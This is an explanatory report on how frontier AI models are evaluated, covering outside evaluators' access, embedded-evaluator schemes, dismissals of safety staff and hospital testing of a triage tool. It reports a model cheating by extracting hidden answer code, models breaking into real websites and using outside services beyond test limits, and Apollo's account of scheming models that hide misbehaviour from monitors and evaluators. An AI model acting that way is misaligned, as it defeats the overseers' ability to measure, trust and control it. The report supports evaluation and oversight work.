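Most of the gap on hidden instructions comes from the number of attempts. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on attacks against outside targets, which fell from 12 per cent of runs to 0.4 per cent when the institute forbade internet use more clearly. The tester and the model were the same in both cases, so a very large gap can arise without a change of tester. The institute contributed by trying a situation that OpenAI's test did not cover.

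ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments in which a system has to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested Astra with two different harnesses in September 2026. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information the model receives. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of earlier steps. The gap shows how much the setup can matter, but because the Foundation measured both scores, it can't show whether OpenAI would have scored its own model more generously.

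The standard score is more useful for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score may be more relevant to a firm that plans to use the same OpenAI features, though puzzle scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle triage.

A fair test of the developer's influence would have the developer and the separate checker run the same tasks on the same version of the system, with the same harness and scoring rules. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, bias or error would be a more likely explanation. Even if their scores agreed, the test they both used could still be unsuitable.

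### Independence and expertise

The people who best understand a model often work for the company that sells it. NTIA found in 2024 that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and benefited from better access to relevant material. Industry groups also told NTIA that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments could make those assessments less thorough. That argument serves the companies' interests, but employees plausibly write more frankly when they don't expect outsiders to read the result.

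*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests that who develops a test should depend on the risk and the kind of test. A government AI safety institute could develop it alone or with outside contractors, governments or companies could fund independent groups to do it, or an AI company could do it itself. The memo is mainly about who designs a test, and someone else may run it, as with SecureBio's virology questions.

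Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is able to develop the test, which depends on expertise, money, access to the model and sometimes permission to see secret information. They then ask which of these candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a company has a conflict of interest, it matters whether a public body could tell that the company's test didn't work. A company could reasonably design a test that others can easily verify, because that requires much less trust than a test nobody else can check.

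They apply this to three examples:

- For tests of whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, they favour government institutes. The work may need classified information as well as extensive access to the model.
- For studies of whether public information from a model helps people with such work, they would have governments fund several independent groups. The necessary information is probably not classified, but few people have the expertise. Governments might also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.
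- For tests of misuse in cyberattacks that only need ordinary access to the model, they recommend the same combination, because there are experts both inside and outside government.

The memo is a framework for judgement, and Thurnherr and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better evaluations. They acknowledge that several of their criteria depend on unsettled questions, such as how large each risk is. The contributors, who came from Apollo Research, SecureBio, the UK institute and other organisations, know the work well, but their employers could benefit from more public spending on tests.

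The escape formula gives another reason to use several groups for the more uncertain risks. When nobody knows how a model might help an attacker, different specialists may try different routes, so they are less likely to miss the same problems. Hiring a second group that uses the first group's questions and methods would cost about as much as hiring one with its own, and would probably find less. For the triage tool, an emergency nurse and a security specialist could make a better pair than two machine-learning engineers, even if the nurse needs help to run the test.

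## Outside evaluators and their access to the companies

Anyone can send questions to an AI company's public model, but only the company can give outside evaluators access to the training data, the monitoring records or a version without safeguards. The company therefore has a lot of influence over what evaluators find.

### What developers and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers publish about their models' effects on society with what others publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later. Only 211 of the later sources were fully third-party, although the paper's summary describes all 248 as third-party. Of the rest, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 combined a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models.

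The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not evaluate, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail for a reader to understand the result. They adjusted these criteria for environmental impact and financial costs.

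Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, with developers scoring lower on all seven subjects. Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for third-party papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly all of these covered the subject in some detail. But they counted a developer's release report even if it left the subject out. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a badly designed test could earn a 3.

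Developers have become less open about some subjects. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said their company downplays bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another thought companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

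Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. A university group could test whether the triage tool underrates women's chest pain by sending it pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex. But outsiders can't use tests to find out which hospitals' records the AI company used for training, how much energy the training used, or what the company paid the people who labelled the data. Only about 8 per cent of developers' release reports mentioned this labour, and outsiders had almost nothing to add. Even energy figures may not be enough to estimate emissions, because some firms that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are.

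Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) because the reports mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. These three evaluators also depend much more on the companies' cooperation.

### From invitation to publication

Close evaluations by outsiders usually begin when a company invites them to test a model. OpenAI says that it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that it lets the testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, they looked at subjects such as long independent tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

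METR (2026) described one such evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, in unusual detail. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post before publication. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and a version without safeguards, both through an online interface, and let it read the model's full chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to the software that runs the model as an agent and written answers to questions about OpenAI's main safety claims. The list of what OpenAI provided does not include training data or earlier checkpoints.

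Giving evaluators access through an interface is a compromise, because both sides have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers worry about their models and trade secrets, while evaluators need to keep their test questions out of training data. An interface protects the model better than it protects the questions, which normally have to pass through the developer's computers.

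The time allowed also varies. Some evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra were near the short end. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model and fix the ones that don't work, but a long evaluation costs the company more and may delay its launch.

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which Sol did more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, while counting it as success gave more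 than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator's conclusions can therefore depend on the company's own figures.

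METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's post only for confidential information. It also says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators like METR can advise a company about a release but cannot stop it. They have more effect when they find a specific fault that the company can fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker might have been able to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker,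 but its specialists found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI says such work has led to real security improvements. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so a long working relationship can be more productive than a single test before launch.

### Four kinds of outsider

METR, Apollo, AISI and researchers with no tie to a company differ in what they look for and in what limits them.

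| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute | Unaffiliated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Nonprofit | Research organisation | Government body | Mostly academics and nonprofits |
| Main interest | What agents can do, and whether people could lose control of them | Whether models deceive their developers | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and monitoring | Wide-ranging, including bias and harmful content |
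| Typical access | Models without safeguards, full reasoning, some internal information | Models before release, some of their reasoning | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Whatever the public can use or download |
| Main limit | Terms that each company negotiates | Time and terms | Companies take part voluntarily | No view of training or internal use |

Unaffiliated researchers are the freest to publish, but they have the least access to the companies' systems. AISI doesn't need the companies' money, but OpenAI describes its agreements with both AISI and CAISI as voluntary, so a company that disliked AISI's findings could presumably give it less access next time.

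Although METR is an outside evaluator, it also has a link to the companies through its founder, Beth Barnes. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests. Working at a company helps an evaluator know where to look, but it may also leave them with some of the company's assumptions, though Barnes says she was among OpenAI's most open internal critics.

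### Risks before the final version

Most outside testing happens shortly before a model's release. By then the company has trained the model and may already be using it internally. Some models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, never reach this stage, so pre-release tests would not cover them.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the final version could also miss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. By Apollo's account, a scheming model escapes detection in the final version if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing obviously wrong while people are watching, and if people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training,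 before it becomes this hard to detect.

Developers can accidentally remove signs of a problem before outside evaluators see the model. Suppose a company's staff notice that a half-trained model often writes about tailoring its answers to the program that grades them. They add training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and the comments disappear. The model may have stopped tailoring its answers, or it may only have stopped writing about it. An outsider who receives only the finished model sees acceptable reasoning and has no reason to suspect a problem. Each fix may be sensible, but after many of them the company has in effect trained the model to look good on the company's own checks.

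Apollo proposes three levels of outside access to training:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test copies of the model saved during training. The company can run the tests itself and return the results, but outsiders learn more if they can change their tests as they go.
- In data inspections, outsiders look at the material and rewards that the model learned from. This could help them tell whether a bad habit came from one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from pressures throughout the training.
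- In process reviews, the company documents what went wrong during training and what it did in response, and outsiders examine the record.

This work can run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. The companies' main objection would probably be that their secrets could leak. Apollo suggests keeping bulk data on the company's own computers, but an evaluator could still remember a valuable trick that can be explained in two sentences. For that, the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

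Apollo admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has seen a model scheme in this sustained way outside experiments, so nobody knows for sure how to test for it. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies adopting them.

METR reached a similar conclusion from its work on Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR thought no ordinary test before release could determine whether it had. Astra came out about ten weeks later, with fewer flags than Sol and less informative reasoning, which is close to the case METR described.

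Models that can tell when they are being tested make the problem worse, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Testing also has to continue after release. UK AISI suggests new tests when a model exceeds the previous best during training or use, when a developer adds a major feature such as web search, and when someone else's invention lets users get more out of an existing model.

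### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same commitment and promised evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator could in principle follow a model through training, read the records of its internal use and ask staff why they made a decision.

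Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies made a second, looser promise at the White House on 29 September. They signed a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The plans left open who would pay these outsiders, what they could see and to whom they would report. A company could plausibly keep this promise by hiring a firm for a narrow review, which would be much less than Altman had offered.

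Between the two events, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier company to embed evaluators under at least five conditions:

1. The company must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
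2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only to protect a few interests, such as trade secrets and privacy, and only within a time limit. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
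4. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach some.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Some of the letter's signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which could get more work and better terms if companies agreed to its conditions. The conditions are still mostly what a sceptical reader would ask for, and the letter also calls for more public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

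Anthropic published its own, shorter list. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. The expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for instance because the model was only pretending to be aligned.

Deep access can still produce weak evidence. An evaluator could spend months in a company's offices and publish little that a reader could check or use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. METR and Redwood ran into this difficulty in the Hugging Face inquiry, where they received so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

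Apollo's plan for its work at OpenAI partly answers this objection, because it starts with claims that could turn out to be false. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not encourage models to work against their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it. Along with its conclusions, Apollo will publish its methods, its limitations and the questions it could not answer.

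### What companies had put in place by December

OpenAI tried the idea on a small scale before making any promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside the company to test the system that monitors its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and their computers stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about and gave the company a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and they could not independently disclose what the company had removed. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

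Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed with four organisations on 16 November.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
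| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic and Faculty, part of Accenture | Models' abilities, resistance to attack and behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, after redactions |
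| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints and records from that run | After redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | After redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", with few details | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

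METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise. Anthropic employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR can also tell the public if it thinks a redaction was unjustified, without revealing the redacted information. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

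Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and the arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or remove the examiners.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way, but they can report that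 OpenAI refused to confirm something.

These rules would make an evaluator's work harder where a company's records are incomplete. During the Hugging Face attack, the people leading the response did not know what another team had already seen. An evaluator who can talk only to approved employees might never speak to the person who has the missing information. But an employee can be wrong or repeat a rumour, so it is reasonable to ask evaluators for some confirmation before they publish.

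Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticises the different terms for each assessor, and notes OpenAI's statement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which no one had forced on OpenAI, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September commitment, and the published terms support that conclusion. OpenAI instead links the programme to the White House accord, a promise it can more plausibly claim to have kept.

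By December, one evaluator had almost the same access as an employee at one company. OpenAI had signed agreements for its first phase, but the reports that would let people judge those agreements had not yet come out.

### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted by CNBC, thinks the problem is partly money, because evaluators need a business model that can support them. The companies that can most easily afford to pay evaluators are the ones they evaluate.

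Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership from December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's first condition would rule out such a partnership but would allow the fee alone, provided that the payment did not depend on the findings. A large consulting firm can survive without one client's testing fees, but it may not want to damage a much larger business relationship by publishing a harsh report.

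Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's. That work may be useful to OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire is probably less independent than an organisation that sets its own questions.

Evaluators who refuse payment from AI companies still depend on them for access. METR, for example, could not easily replace Anthropic or OpenAI with another developer of equally capable models. The secure funding that the Forum's letter asks for would not remove this dependence.

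### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to help them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings about the company's declining ability to monitor its agents.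 Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

Wang gave a different account of her own case. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three fired safety researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to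 outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for good legal reasons, and the former employees have an obvious interest in their own version. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the dispute.

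Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. According to Balesni, former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak. A company needs rules about secrets, and some employees may break them. But if the rules are vague, a careful employee will say as little as possible to an evaluator, even about things the evaluator is allowed to know. Clear written permission to discuss particular subjects would help both sides and make it easier to check afterwards whether someone had gone beyond what was allowed.

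### When an outside test goes wrong

Outside evaluators can cause harm too. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by Irregular, a cybersecurity company that tests models for OpenAI, and by AISI. In both organisations' tests, a model had to break into simulated computer systems and find hidden information.

| | Irregular's test | AISI's test |
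|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose, so that models could download tools |
| What the models were told | They had no internet access | Which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet |
| What went wrong | A model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target | Models used real outside accounts and services without permission |
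| When OpenAI heard | 29 July | 3 August |
| Who investigated | Irregular | AISI |

In Irregular's test, the model appears to have mistaken the real website for part of the exercise. It was doing what Irregular had asked, but with false information about where it was. OpenAI attributed the incident to the faulty test environment and said the model broke in through a basic security weakness. Irregular stopped the tests and began repairs, and the affected outsiders were notified. Irregular had found no effects beyond the website's own data, but had not finished its audit.

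Blame is harder to assign in AISI's case. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another company's models. AISI considered Sol's actions unauthorised and unnecessary for the task, but it also said that a possible cause was its own failure to explain how the agents could use the internet. In AISI's later tests, Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the instructions about internet use were clearer, which suggests that this failure may well have mattered.

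AISI began the test on 25 July and noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It contained the activity within about an hour, but OpenAI didn't hear about it until six days later. OpenAI knew the model best but had little chance to help in the meantime.

OpenAI also had a part in both incidents, since it supplied models with reduced safeguards for the tests. It stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, arranges monitoring and learns of incidents. This suggests that its earlier agreements had left some of these points unclear.

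Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. Anthropic's three cases, in which its models reached other organisations' systems, also involved a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR, which did not run the tests, was investigating Anthropic's cases. By contrast, the accounts of the Irregular and AISI incidents come mainly from the organisations involved.

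A hospital faces a smaller version of the same problem if it hires a security firm to attack the triage tool. Somebody has to confirm before the test that the tool is disconnected from real patients' records, then watch the test and have the authority to stop it. If the hospital and the firm each assume the other is doing this, they may not notice the mistake until a real patient is given the wrong urgency level.

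## What deployers check before they use a system

The hospital in the triage example can't inspect the AI company's training data or change the model, but it has the patients, nurses and records that earlier testers lacked. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the safety of a system in its context of use "downstream". It uses "upstream" for work on frontier models, which usually deals with dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

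Many deployers do only part of the testing and monitoring that falls to them. In 2024, just under half of the US hospitals that used predictive models tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and monitored them afterwards (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). About a third did none of these three things for most of their models.

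### What only the deployer can test

A model that works well elsewhere can do badly on a hospital's own patients. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* applied existing models to patients in Maryland and Florida to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. One model, from the federal agency that runs Medicare, did poorly in both states as supplied. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced its bias between groups of patients. Results also varied widely between hospitals, so a single hospital could not have relied on a good statewide result alone.

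The hospital also has to test how its own staff use the tool. An experienced nurse may ignore a wrong urgency level that a new nurse might accept on a night shift. The software firm can try its screen on a few volunteers, but it can't reproduce a night shift at a particular hospital.

The tool's permissions determine how far a mistake can spread. If the tool only displays an urgency level, a nurse can still overrule it. If the hospital also lets it reorder the waiting list, a patient may lose their place before anyone has looked at the result. The hospital grants these permissions, so it needs to test the tool with exactly the same ones, on a copy of the system that contains no real patient records.

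The hospital's procedures affect how dangerous a system's error is. If a nurse checks everyone in the waiting room each hour, a patient whose heart attack the system underrated should wait no more than an hour to be checked again. Without those checks, the patient could wait all evening.

### Safety and the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. The essay is mainly about misuse, such as phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful website or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is in the website or attachment, which the model never sees. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, developers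 would have to make it refuse to write any email.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email. They still think red teaming is useful, mostly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

The triage tool raises a different problem because nobody is trying to misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies to many accidents, though less strongly. They make an exception for the danger that people will rely too much on a flawed model's medical advice, where they say studying the model makes sense. So their argument doesn't remove the AI company's responsibility to test how well its model handles medical questions. It also helps explain why those tests can't settle whether the hospital should use the tool.

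Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where it is used, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it is important that models refuse to make them.

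The case for work on the model has become stronger since 2024. A hospital can't retrain a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, and it can't expect to notice the problem when OpenAI doubts that it could reliably detect it itself. The essay's example about biological weapons is also weaker now. The essay argued that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored far above expert virologists on questions about failed laboratory experiments. The essay's other point about biology still holds, since most of what an attacker would ask is ordinary biology.

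Some dangers that a deployer can't deal with can still be handled without changing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company running a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more about a user's purpose than a single request does. The AI company can do this for all its customers, while the hospital sees only its own use.

### A local check of the triage tool

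Before any test, the hospital should write down what the tool is for and what would count as failure. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends specifying the patients, the expected benefit, the unacceptable failures and when staff should not use the system. For the triage tool, the hospital might exclude children from its use and list sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room as an unacceptable failure.

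**A trial on past records.** Suppose the emergency department sees 5,000 patients a month, and 100 of them need the highest urgency level. The hospital runs the tool on a month of old notes and compares the urgency levels it assigns with the care those patients turned out to need. To avoid leakage, the hospital must use each note as the nurse first wrote it. It must also define "needed" carefully, because a poor definition can make a tool look more accurate than it is, as happened with the Epic sepsis model.

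If the tool underrates four of the 100 most urgent patients, the best estimate of its miss rate is 4 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 10 per cent. Smaller groups are harder to judge. Suppose 12 of the 100 are elderly patients with a serious infection but no fever, and the tool rates all 12 correctly. A tool that missed 22 per cent of such patients would still have about a one in 20 chance of doing that well. The hospital would need to find more of these patients in older records before relying on the result.

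A deployer should also compare a system's results between groups. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a Californian health system did this with its own model, which predicts emergency visits and unplanned admissions over the next 12 months. Staff compared the predictions with what happened to patients from different ethnic groups, genders and neighbourhoods.

The hospital then compares the tool with its nurses by running it on new patients and hiding its levels from the nurses. If the tool and the nurses disagree about 400 patients, senior clinicians can review those cases without knowing which level came from the tool. They should also review some cases where the tool and the nurse agreed, because both may have missed the same thing. The comparison may show that the tool is worse than the nurses overall but better at one kind of case, which would be a reason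 to use it only for those cases.

A trial that hides the tool's answers from nurses can't show how they will behave once they see them. The hospital could begin with limited use, for adult patients on the day shift, and ask each nurse to record a level before the tool displays its own. It can then count how often the tool led a nurse to correct a mistake and how often it led a nurse to change a correct level to a wrong one.

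A hospital should also measure the extra work a system creates for staff. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and related clinical tasks. Systems whose output was good on average could still make serious errors and need a lot of checking by staff. Workload, speed and safety did not consistently improve together, so a hospital that measures only the time saved could miss a new danger.

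**Monitoring.** A system's accuracy can change once it is in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a system for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. An average for the whole hospital can also hide a problem in one group of patients, so the hospital should keep checking each group separately. How often nurses overrule the tool is a useful early sign, because the hospital knows this immediately but may not learn for days whether a level was right.

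**A rule for switching it off.** People find it easier to set a limit before they depend on a tool. Suppose the hospital accepts a miss rate of 2 per cent among its 100 most urgent patients each month, and decides to switch the tool off if it misses six or more in a month. A tool that stays at 2 per cent would reach six by chance about once in five years. If the miss rate rose to 6 per cent, the hospital would have a 56 per cent chance of switching the tool off in the first month, and about an 81 per cent chance of doing so within two months. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

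A rule based on monthly counts is too slow for some failures. One clearly dangerous mistake should start a review the same day, and someone on every shift should have the authority to turn the tool off. Nurses also need enough practice without the tool to take over when it is turned off.

### How many hospitals test their own tools

The best figures come from a yearly survey of US hospitals. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey, according to a summary by the university. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports.

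*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares that survey with the next one. Its figures for 2023 differ slightly from Nong's, probably because the two teams treated incomplete answers differently.

| Practice | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI within their health-record system | 66% | 71% |
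| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored or re-evaluated all or most models in use | Not asked | 58% |

The last three rows cover only hospitals that used predictive AI, 1,696 of them in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024. Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey but counted more hospitals as users (1,752), and found somewhat lower rates. In their analysis, 47 per cent of hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models. Another 33 per cent did none of the checks on most or all of their models, though some of these hospitals may have checked a few.

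Testing became more common in a single year, but hospitals do less than guidance recommends. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* compared 19 sets of recommendations for managing medical AI, and 16 stressed maintenance and monitoring.

One person, usually the chief information officer, answered the survey for each hospital, and only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The survey didn't measure the quality of the tests, so a hospital that spent an afternoon testing a system on 50 old records could give the same answer as one that ran a month-long trial.

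In 2024, 15 per cent of survey respondents didn't know whether their hospital tested its models for accuracy, 21 per cent didn't know whether it tested them for bias, and 18 per cent didn't know whether it monitored them. Someone else in the hospital may have known. Chang and colleagues also found that 74 per cent of hospitals made more than one group or person accountable for evaluation, such as a special committee, department heads and a senior executive. When responsibility is shared this way, each reviewer needs to know which checks the others have done.

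Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025, mostly to write up conversations between doctors and patients. In 2024, 32 per cent had used it and another 25 per cent planned to start within a year. The 2025 results don't include how many hospitals tested these tools. In the 2024 survey, 28 per cent of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI, which gives some reason for concern.

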